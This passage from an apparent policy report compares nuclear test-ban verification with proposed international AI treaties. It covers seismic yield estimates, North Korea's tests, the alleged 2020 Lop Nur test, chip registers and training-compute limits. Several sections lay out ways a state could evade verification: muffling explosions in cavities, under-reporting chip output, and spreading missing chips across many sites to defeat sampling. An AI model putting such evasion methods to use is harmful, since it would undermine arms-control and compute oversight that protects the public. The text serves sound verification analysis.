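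Random errors made the argument harder to settle. The US government put the uncertainty of its seismic estimates at about a factor of two, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been anything from 75 to 300. Even with a perfect correction, a state that tested at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit in about half its tests. No single estimate could prove cheating, so analysts had to look at the pattern of Soviet tests. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did so in 1988 and concluded that the pattern was consistent with Soviet observance of the limit.

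The treaty's protocol required each country to give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, which would have calibrated the seismic estimates. But the countries were to exchange this data only when the treaty was ratified. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, recalled in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that arguments over Soviet cheating had stalled the treaty in the Senate. Doubts about Soviet yields therefore delayed the release of data that could have reduced those doubts. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, counts about 300 more underground tests by each country before the treaty entered into force in 1990.

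In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the Kazakh test site. The recordings supported the view that seismic waves lose little energy as they pass through the ground there.

The Reagan administration wanted a measurement that did not depend on the rock beneath the site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole drilled close to the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface track how fast it shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. American officials said this gave the yield to within about 30%, so a reading of 150 kilotons would mean a true value between roughly 115 and 195. The method also required the testing country to let foreign technicians work for weeks within metres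 of a nuclear device.

In 1988 both countries accepted that intrusion as a trial, known as the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured the yield of an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured the yield of a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Seismic stations recorded both. Each side then knew both the magnitude and the independently measured yield of an explosion at the other's test site, which is enough to fix the constant in the formula for that site. Published seismic estimates of the Soviet explosion's yield came within about 10% of the on-site figures reported in the press.

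In 1990, a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the right to take on-site measurements of each other's tests planned above 50 kilotons and to inspect the ground at tests planned above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October. Drafts of AI treaties now cite it as a precedent for limits on training.

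### North Korea's six tests

The strongest evidence that the CTBTO's network works is that it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons this century. It has never let anyone calibrate its test site, so the yields remain uncertain. The table compares the yields given by the hard-rock formula with the range of most outside estimates.

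| Test | Magnitude (mb) | Yield from the formula | Outside estimates | Xenon found by the CTBTO's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kilotons | Under 1 | In Canada, about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 | About 2–5 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 | About 6–16 | In Japan, 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 | About 6–15 | No clear detection |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 | About 10–25 | None |
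| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 | About 100–250 | No clear detection |

For the smaller tests, the formula gives lower yields than most estimates, partly because North Korea fired them deep inside a mountain. At greater depth, the weight of the rock holds the explosion in more tightly, so a given yield produces weaker seismic waves.

The monitoring network clearly detected xenon after only two of North Korea's six tests. In 2006 the gas reached a station at Yellowknife, about 7,000 kilometres away, and analysts had to allow for xenon from an isotope factory elsewhere in Canada. In 2013 it reached Takasaki in Japan nearly eight weeks after the explosion, probably because it had been trapped underground. By then the xenon-133, which has a half-life of 5.2 days, had fallen to less than a thousandth of its original amount, but its ratio to the longer-lived xenon-131m was still consistent with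 a nuclear explosion more than 50 days earlier. South Korea reported that its own detectors found traces of xenon after the 2017 test, which was by far the largest.

Nobody doubted that the other four tests were nuclear, because North Korea announced them and the seismic signals came from its known test site. If a state tested at a new site and denied it, and no gas escaped, other governments would have much less evidence.

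### Tests that are too small or too quiet

The CTBTO says its network can detect explosions anywhere in the world with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield. That yield corresponds to a magnitude of 4.2 in the hard-rock formula. Kitov's figures for the Lop Nur region fit this. The CTBTO catalogued more than 5,000 seismic events in and around the region from 2003 to 2025, but the catalogue looks complete only down to about magnitude 4.0 and is missing many real events below that.

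Analysts can find more events by using waveform cross-correlation, which searches the recordings for signals shaped like those of a past event at the same spot. Kitov reports that it lowers the detection threshold by an order of magnitude. If this means detecting waves a tenth the size, the threshold falls by one unit of magnitude, which corresponds to a yield about 20 times lower. In trials, the technique added 50% to 70% more events to the official bulletin after human review. It needs a past event nearby, so it works best at old test sites. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2020 report from a centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, which said the threshold at known sites could be a few tons or less.

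Detecting a small event is easier than identifying it. As the signal weakens, fewer stations record it, the shear waves become hard to distinguish from noise, and comparing wave types becomes unreliable.

A tester can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the waves that reach the surrounding rock, a method called decoupling. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, the greatest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in a salt formation, and the expected factor in harder rock was 20 to 40. In theory, a factor of 20 would make a 10-kiloton test look like one of 500 tonnes. But a bigger bomb needs a bigger cavity, and satellite images may show the digging. The tester also can't know in advance how well the muffling will work, and gas may still leak out through cracks.

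How much these limits matter depends on what a state could learn from an undetected test. The National Academies report judged that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield designs. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a state could pursue better implosion designs. A state could not test a full-sized thermonuclear weapon without being detected.

The legal limit is far below what the instruments can detect. The CTBT bans "any nuclear explosion" but does not define one. The United States interprets this as a zero-yield standard, which forbids any test that produces a supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Subcritical tests, which squeeze plutonium without starting such a reaction, remain legal, and SWP counts 34 by the United States since 1992. A test that barely becomes supercritical may release less energy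 than a few kilograms of TNT, and no distant station could tell it from a legal one.

The dispute is over whether every country observes this standard. In 2019, a group of senior advisers to the CTBTO stated that all signatories shared the zero-yield understanding (CTBTO, 2019). The following year, the US government charged that Russian and Chinese activities were inconsistent with it (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*). The US repeated the charge against Russia in its next annual review. Some American critics of the treaty have argued that Russia privately interprets the ban more loosely. The published evidence cannot settle the matter because the alleged experiments would be too small to detect.

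### The event of 22 June 2020

In February 2026 the United States made a more specific accusation when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled it to avoid detection. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reported the details his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave on 17 February. Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away, and that there was very little possibility it was anything but a single explosion. China called the allegation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

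On 6 February, the CTBTO said its system had detected no event that day consistent with a nuclear weapon test. On 17 February, it said that at 9:18 UTC its system had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", far below the 500-tonne level, and that it could not assess their cause from these data alone. Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation mentioned the events only in the second statement. The statements are compatible because a signal can appear in the recordings but be too weak to count as evidence of a test.

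The location is uncertain. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) noted that the CTBTO's coordinates lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site. They also lie about 60 kilometres from each other, although the errors for signals this weak may be just as large. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that analysed the same signal, said it could not locate the source precisely because only one station had recorded the signal well. It found strong compressional waves, which fit an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look the same from one station. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), NORSAR's Ben Dando said there was no strong conclusive evidence either way.

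The yield is just as uncertain. The hard-rock formula gives about 5 tonnes for magnitude 2.75, though it was derived from much larger tests. NORSAR's range was 3 to 15 tonnes, and SWP reports an American estimate of 10 tons. If China had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been 200 to 400 tons, too much for a legal experiment, but the seismic record does not show any muffling.

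SWP takes the allegation more seriously than NORSAR does and interprets the second signal as the collapse of the cavity after the explosion. This is physically possible. About eight minutes after North Korea's 2017 test, stations recorded a smaller event that seismologists attributed to a collapse. But SWP also places the event beneath the test site and says the signal fits neither an earthquake nor a mining blast. The CTBTO's and NORSAR's analyses do not support that much certainty.

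Other searches have added little evidence about the alleged test. Kitov reprocessed the CTBTO's recordings for 21 to 23 June with cross-correlation and found 30 events in the region, while the official bulletin lists one. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests mining and other industry. Analysts have not reviewed these events, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the alleged test. The bulletin's event, at 10:38, was over an hour too late and, in Kitov's view, too strong to be mistaken for the test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the images neither supported nor disproved the claim. As of March 2026, when Osugi wrote, nobody had announced finding any radioactive traces.

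An earlier case supports caution. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian test after an event of about magnitude 3.3 near the Arctic test site of Novaya Zemlya. Further analysis placed it under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres away, and most seismologists concluded that it was an earthquake. The 1997 event was stronger than the one in 2020, and more stations recorded it. The United States may have other, unpublished intelligence about Lop Nur. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

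### Inspections and the bargain of 1963

The CTBT would let a member state request an on-site inspection in a doubtful case like this one. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed, a team would search the area for radioactive gas, disturbed ground and a buried cavity. But no state can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, which still requires nine more ratifications. An inspection would also have been difficult here. The inspection area may not stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction, so it could not have covered both of the CTBTO's locations. A team would also need to arrive within months, before the radioactive gases decay, but the accusation came more than five years after the event.

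Disagreement over on-site inspections kept underground explosions out of the first test ban treaty. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a full ban in 1958, seismologists could not reliably distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect unexplained events on Soviet territory, at first around 20 a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded inspections as a cover for spying and would accept only a token number.

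By the end of 1962 the two sides were close to an agreement. In December, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year, because he believed American negotiators had privately said this would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiators had mentioned eight to ten. The Americans came down to seven in February 1963. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, felt that he had been misled, and would not go higher. The two governments also had not settled how large an area an inspection team could search or who would choose its members.

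Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have covered many of the unexplained events. If the stations had left 70 events a year unexplained on Soviet territory, three inspections chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of reaching a single secret test, and seven would have had a 10% chance. Inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious events, and a cheater would have had to worry about every inspection. Kennedy also faced political difficulty because he needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought seven was already too few.

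In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections and proposed a ban covering only the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where each side could detect the other's tests without entering its territory. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

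## Chip registers and production monitoring modelled on material accounting

A training run is much harder for outsiders to detect than a nuclear test, so the drafters of AI treaties start with the hardware, which inspectors can visit and count. One of the most detailed texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers at this American non-profit expect superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with present methods.

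The draft treaty has fifteen articles, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Articles V and VI set up an accounting system for chips, and nearly every step in it has a counterpart in nuclear safeguards.

### Declaring and moving chips

The rules apply to any cluster of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by a fast network, or working on the same job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, exceed the threshold. Each government must declare the sites of such clusters to a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, and let inspectors in. Smaller clusters can stay undeclared as long as their owners do not combine them. This exempts hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

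Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The inspectorate can also order a government to gather its chips into fewer places, a power the IAEA does not have over uranium.

Scher and colleagues want fewer sites because they are easier to inspect and easier to disable if a government attempts breakout, racing to the banned result before others can respond. Governments may be reluctant to make their sites easier to disable. Iran already has that worry about its nuclear sites, and Article XII of the draft allows military action against AI hardware as a last resort. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But each could have struck back after an attack, and a state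 with its chips in a few known buildings might have no comparable protection.

The table sets the draft's main steps beside the standard agreement that the IAEA signs with states under the NPT.

| Step | Draft AI agreement | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What a state declares | Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | All nuclear material in peaceful use, once it is pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making |
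| First declaration | Register within 120 days of entry into force | Initial report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Updates | At least every 90 days | Within 30 days of the end of any month in which the stock changed |
| Movements | 14 days' notice and prior approval, at home or abroad | About two weeks' notice of larger exports, and reports afterwards for domestic moves |
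| Leaving the accounts | Certificate of supervised destruction | IAEA agrees that the material is used up, diluted or practically unrecoverable |
| Production | Monitoring from the chip and memory factories onwards | Monitoring of the material, but mostly not of the factories that make the machines |

The register lists the chips' location, type and number, the links between them, and any serial numbers. Its deadlines are looser than the nuclear ones. The 120-day deadline is perhaps reasonable, because a government also has to find its clusters and move them within that time. A 90-day gap between updates would be a serious weakness if chips could move freely in the meantime.

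Article V's rule on movements is much stricter than the IAEA's. The IAEA learns of a shipment between two plants in the same country after it has happened. Under Article V, nobody may transfer AI chips until the inspectorate approves, and inspectors may watch the move. For exports, both governments have to agree with the inspectorate on the route, who holds the chips on the way and how the buyer receives them. Between two updates, an honestly kept register should change only in ways that the inspectorate already knows about.

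A broken or surplus chip stays on the register as a working one until the inspectorate certifies its destruction, and nobody may sell its parts without permission. Otherwise an operator could write off good chips as scrap and run them elsewhere. Baker's 2023 study offers the cheaper option of locking retired chips away until they are obsolete. That would not work for plutonium, whose main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years. It might not work under this draft either, because Article VIII restricts research on faster chips, and old chips keep more of their value if new ones stop improving.

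### Following chips out of the factory

Article VI extends the accounts back to the factories. Monitoring starts when a plant makes the logic chip (the processor) or the high-bandwidth memory beside it. It continues through testing, packaging and server assembly until the finished chip is in a declared cluster. Any plant that inspectors cannot track must stop making AI chips.

The inspectorate would normally approve sales of chips between members and refuse sales to outsiders. The rules for chipmaking machines are tighter, and even a sale between members needs the unanimous agreement of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory keeps producing them, so a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

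Monitoring looks feasible because few companies make the essential parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that governments could reliably track new chips today, because in the worst case they could halt production at a handful of plants. They assess technical feasibility and set aside commerce and sovereignty.

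Sovereignty complicates the monitoring of chip production. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which cannot easily sign a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. They also acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain. Chinese factories would probably be the hardest for foreigners to monitor, and China is one of the two parties whose compliance matters most.

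Ordinary nuclear safeguards offer little guidance on monitoring factories, because they track nuclear material and mostly leave out the machines that process it. The closest precedent is the 2015 Iran deal, which let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge rotors and bellows. Iran began to withdraw that access in February 2021, and the agency has since said it lost continuity of knowledge of how many of these parts Iran has made. Rotors can be counted, as chips can, but inspectors who miss a year of production can't correct the total by counting again, because they don't know what else exists or where to look.

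Baker's scheme covers three ways of making chips in secret. A factory could under-report its output, install machines it never declared, or operate without outsiders knowing it exists. To detect the first two, inspectors could put counters on the machines, compare purchases of materials with the declared output, and check what leaves through the gates. American and Soviet inspectors monitored exits under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed them to stay outside a missile factory for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying the vehicles that came out. AI chips would be harder to detect this way, because several hundred would fit in a van, while a missile stage fills a lorry.

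The factory is also the one place where chip accounts would have something like the MUF of a bulk nuclear plant. A silicon wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. Flaws ruin some of them, and the share that works, called the yield, varies. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers and reports a yield of 70% when the true figure is 71%. It then has 6,000 working processors missing from its accounts. Inspectors could reduce this error by tracking each processor from the wafer onwards and supervising the destruction of rejects. They could also compare the plant's reports with memory production. Each H100 uses five stacks of memory, so 6,000 hidden chips would need 30,000 stacks that the memory makers also failed to report.

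### The balance and its opening figure

For a data centre, the chip equivalent of the nuclear balance is:

**missing chips = (opening register + chips received − chips shipped − chips destroyed) − chips counted**

Worldwide, shipments and receipts cancel out, and the only additions are newly made chips. The result should be exactly zero, as with a store of sealed fuel assemblies.

A registered chip is easier to track than plutonium. Inspectors count chips instead of weighing them, so their error doesn't have to grow with the size of the site. A thief can't remove 2% of every chip, as one could remove 2% of the plutonium from every can in a store. An operator can't easily fill a gap with chips borrowed from another site, because the serial numbers would be wrong. Chips also aren't created as a by-product, as plutonium is in a running reactor.

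An operator could still put a dummy in the rack or copy a serial number onto a weaker chip. Inspectors would therefore need a quick way to check that a chip matches its label, just as they use radiation detectors to check sealed cans of nuclear material. They would also have to record the type of each chip, because the treaty limits computing capacity, which can't be calculated from the number of chips alone.

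The opening register is much harder to compile because chip makers have already sold millions of AI chips that no inspector tracked. The closest thing to an inventory is a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The table gives these estimates in H100-equivalents, as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

| Part of the stock | Millions | What a register would still need |
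|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI chips | 20.2 | |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | The buildings, in most cases |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | The owners and the buildings |
| Other owners | 3.36 | The buildings and, for many, the owners |

Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only about 15% of the total, or 3 million chips. It looked for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so a government with legal powers would find far more. Companies know where their own chips are, so requiring them to declare their chips would probably locate most of the 15.7 million quickly. The rest would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The total also goes out of date quickly. If factories made 10 million chips a year, about 27,000 would join the register every day.

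Governments could check declarations against sales records. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of these records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and let foreign inspectors examine samples. Smuggled chips disappear from such records, and Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China through smuggling. Owners of these chips have a reason not to declare them, so the draft's appendix offers payments and cheap electricity to people who bring chips in, with lower payments for broken ones.

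The IAEA has faced the same problem when a state with an existing nuclear programme first declares its material. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it declared. Inspectors found the discrepancy because reprocessing leaves chemical traces that they can date. Hiding a chip bought in 2024 leaves no such trace in the chips its owner declares.

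### A cap on new chips

Governments can control new chip production much more directly than existing chips. The last paragraph of Article VI allows the Executive Council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to build a stockpile that a country leaving the treaty could use for a quick breakout.

Nuclear diplomats have proposed a similar measure, a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for one in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995. Apart from a few weeks in 1998, no negotiations have taken place. The Conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the talks for years, objecting that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's larger stocks. The United States, Russia, Britain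 and France say they have stopped producing fissile material for weapons, but no treaty lets inspectors confirm it.

China could make Pakistan's objection about chips. On Epoch AI's figures it holds 1.12 million of the 20.2 million, about 6%, although smuggling makes that number uncertain. A cap would at first freeze the gap. But chips age much faster than plutonium, so the opening stock matters less with every year. If production stays constant, the stock settles at a level that depends only on the cap and on how long chips last:

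**long-run stock = yearly production × service life**

With a cap of 2 million H100-equivalents a year and a service life of five years, the world's stock would settle at 10 million, about half of Epoch AI's figure. Chips made before the treaty would be out of service by then. In practice the decline would be slower, because owners who couldn't buy replacements would keep old chips running longer. Each country's share of new chips would decide who was ahead, and the draft does not specify these shares.

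Caps are unusual even among proposals for strict control. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations and six include tracking of production, but only two include a production cap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention limits on manufacturing only as a costly way to gain time. Scher and colleagues go further and consider a ban on all new AI chips if smuggling proves impossible to stop. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but the world would lose the benefits of new ones, and inspectors would still have to visit the factories. Adopting a cap would take fewer votes than a fissile treaty, since the Council starts with two members and the Conference has 65, but either Council member could veto it.

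### How many missing chips matter

The IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium is based on the amount needed for a bomb. Computing has no comparable natural threshold, so negotiators would have to choose a limit from which to derive a significant quantity of chips. The draft does not define such a quantity, but its training limit of 10^24 FLOP can be used to derive a rough figure.

An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, twice its speed at 16 bits, and the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full one. At half utilisation, a chip completes just under 10^15 operations per second. A violator who wanted to reach the limit in 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds, would need:

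**10^24 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15 × 2.59 × 10^6) ≈ 390 chips**

The chips would fill 49 servers, cost about $12 million at 2025 prices, and make up one in every 52,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's total. The number of chips depends on the assumptions, and rises to about 960 with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

It depends even more on time, since a violator with fewer chips can run them for longer.

| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | H100s needed |
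|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,670 |
| 30 days | 390 |
| 90 days | 130 |
| 1 year | 32 |
| 2 years | 16 |

The last row is the largest cluster an owner may keep without declaring it. Twenty-five such owners would together have 400 chips, more than the 30-day quantity. The draft forbids them to pool their chips, but the register would not list any of those chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and decided against it. They expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters, and they rely on whistleblowers and monitoring of sales for the rest.

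The IAEA has used the same 8 kg threshold for decades, but the chip threshold may change. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to produce more capable models from a training run of the same size, so the draft lets the inspectorate revise its limits. If the inspectorate cut the training limit to 10^23 FLOP, the 30-day quantity would fall to 39 chips.

### Checking the register by sampling

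Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 H100s. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random from its register, and the operator has to produce those chips. This is how Baker would look for chips that have gone missing, and the IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of checks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap if 390 chips are missing:

**100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/390)) ≈ 765 chips**

Those 765 checks cover less than 1% of the site, and a small team could probably manage them. If only 16 chips are missing, the same formula requires about 17,000 checks, or one chip in six, so a cheater might take a few chips from each of many sites. If 25 sites of this size each lost 16 chips, 765 checks at one site would have only a 12% chance of finding a gap, but the same number of checks at each of the 25 sites would together have a 95% chance. The method works as long as inspectors check every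 site at the same rate, which is another reason to have fewer sites.

Faster chips make inspection harder. If each chip is four times as fast as an H100, a violator needs only 98, and inspectors have to check about 3,000 out of 100,000.

The register also has to be very accurate. If clerical errors affected one entry in a thousand at an honest site, 765 checks would find at least one of them 54% of the time. Inspectors would then have to trace the chip, and a site that was cheating could claim that its discrepancies were clerical errors too.

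To find chips that were never registered, which sampling serial numbers from the register can't reveal, Baker would have inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and look up some of their serial numbers in the register. Inspectors would also search areas that supposedly contain no chips, and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips ahead of them. Because an operator might claim that a requested chip had just left for another site, Baker would require data centres to keep each chip for a minimum period.

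Baker estimated in 2023 that these measures would cost no more than about ten times as much as nuclear inspections, and possibly less. By Baker's rough count, the IAEA was then checking 165,000 items a year, including 25,000 seals. Baker assumed that a violation would require using 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Even with 2.5 billion chips in the world, inspectors would need to check only 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90% chance of detecting a violation.

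The draft treaty's limit changes this result. If 390 chips can complete a violation in 30 days, inspectors need a new sample about once a month. For Epoch AI's 20.2 million chips, that means about 155,000 checks a month, or 1.9 million a year. This is 11 times the IAEA's total, or about 9 times at the 90% detection probability Baker used, which is close to the edge of what Baker counted as comparable.

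The chip time lost to interruptions would grow far more. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and calculated a loss of about 0.006% of chip time. With the monthly samples, the loss would be about 2.5%. Inspectors would avoid most of this loss if they could identify a chip without stopping the servers around it.

### From counting chips to declaring their use

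Baker found at least five layers of defence against hidden chips in the 2023 scheme, including factory checks, inspections, cameras, satellites and informants. Baker tentatively called the system highly reliable, but presented it to show that known methods could work and did not recommend it. Most of the layers depend on the host government, which must permit the inspectors, cameras and counters on machines. Iran withdrew that permission within weeks in 2025. If another government did the same, only satellites, spies and informants would remain.

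The 2025 report by Baker and colleagues gives the register a smaller role. It adapts the IAEA's tests of whether a declaration is correct and complete, but owners and users of large clusters would have to declare what their chips compute as well as how many they have. Baker and colleagues think a register of individual chips would make these declarations easier to verify but is not strictly necessary. They consider declaring ownership less sensitive than declaring use, because a rival would learn little of commercial value from a list of data centres but a great deal from a company's training code.

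They also set the threshold much higher, at thousands of chips running for several months. They reason that 100 high-end gaming cards have about the same computing power as 33 H100s, so a treaty that covered tens of AI chips would have to monitor ordinary consumers. But 2,000 H100s running for 90 days, at the speed assumed above, would complete about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the limit in the draft treaty, so a system that ignored everything smaller could not enforce that limit.

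Baker and colleagues also argue that the whole system is only as strong as its weakest check, because a violator will choose the one that is easiest to evade. By that reasoning, inspectors who could not tell what the registered chips were computing would gain little from improving a register already accurate to within a few hundred chips.

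## Training limits modelled on the threshold test ban

A chip register records where computing capacity is. Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits one use of that capacity, the training of AI models. The precedent for this limit is the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974.

### What Article IV allows

Article IV sorts training runs by the total FLOP they use. The last column of the table gives the time each would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster an owner may keep undeclared, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

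| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that already exists | Banned | More than 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

A developer planning a run in the monitored band must report it in advance, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The inspectors may study the code and data on site but may not take storage devices away. During the run, the inspectorate can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

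The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a looser version. Under its *Article IV*, a developer may go ahead if the inspectorate has not replied within 30 days, though the inspectorate can extend the deadline any number of times. An understaffed inspectorate would delay fewer runs under that rule but let more go ahead unreviewed. Under the stricter rule, the United States and China can each veto any medium-sized training run in any member country.

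Scher and colleagues set the main limit slightly below the size of runs that were producing near-frontier models in mid-2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They judged models trained with 10^22 FLOP to be harmless so far. The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that developers trained before the treaty. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 existing models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty can't stop people from running them, but it can forbid the large amounts of further training that would make them more capable.

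### What the draft takes from 1974

A numerical cap is attractive mainly because it replaces a judgement. If a treaty banned "dangerous" training, each government would decide for itself what was dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect a cap to prevent the resulting disputes. The 1974 treaty only partly supports this, because the two governments agreed on the number and then argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it.

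Both limits also restrict development but not existing products. Each superpower had carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty stopped further tests of that size but did not require either country to give up the warheads it had developed through earlier tests. Article IV would likewise let people keep using models that are already above the limit.

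*Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a document in the Gerald Ford presidential library, predicted that the 1974 cap would significantly reduce the explosive force of new warheads. The effect was weaker because designers could test at lower yields and calculate how a warhead would perform at full power. In the 1980s the United States introduced missile warheads of about 300 and 450 kilotons without testing them at full power. AI developers also use small runs to predict the results of larger ones, but they still have to carry out the large run to get the model, so a training limit should work better than a test limit in this respect.

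The 1974 treaty is a poor precedent for advance notice. Its protocol required each side to describe the geology of its testing areas, but to give a test's coordinates only after carrying it out (FAS, *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*). Stricter protocols added advance notice in 1990. One of them belongs to a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasts for digging canals. It required a state planning an explosion above 35 kilotons to notify the other side at least 180 days before it began placing the explosive (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet*).

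Even then, the other side could only measure or inspect. The testing state kept exclusive control of the explosion and did not have to wait if the other side's equipment failed. Neither superpower ever accepted a rival's veto over its tests, whereas Article IV would give the United States and China a veto over each other's training runs.

Designers can't predict a nuclear test's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150-kiloton limit a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes no such allowance. Under its Article II, the parties would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, and Article XII allows military action as a last resort against such training. Accidental breaches should be rarer with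 AI, because a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance and stop the run when it reaches the limit, which is impossible with a nuclear explosion.

### What a FLOP figure stands for

A kiloton is a unit of explosive energy, and the damage follows from that energy by well-understood physics. FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, but two developers can use the same amount and get models of very different ability, depending on their methods and data.

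Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards would be too late to prevent its creation. They limit training FLOP instead, which is easy to define and to estimate before a run begins. They concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think one set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

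Because the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full one, developers can't lower the figure by using less precise arithmetic.

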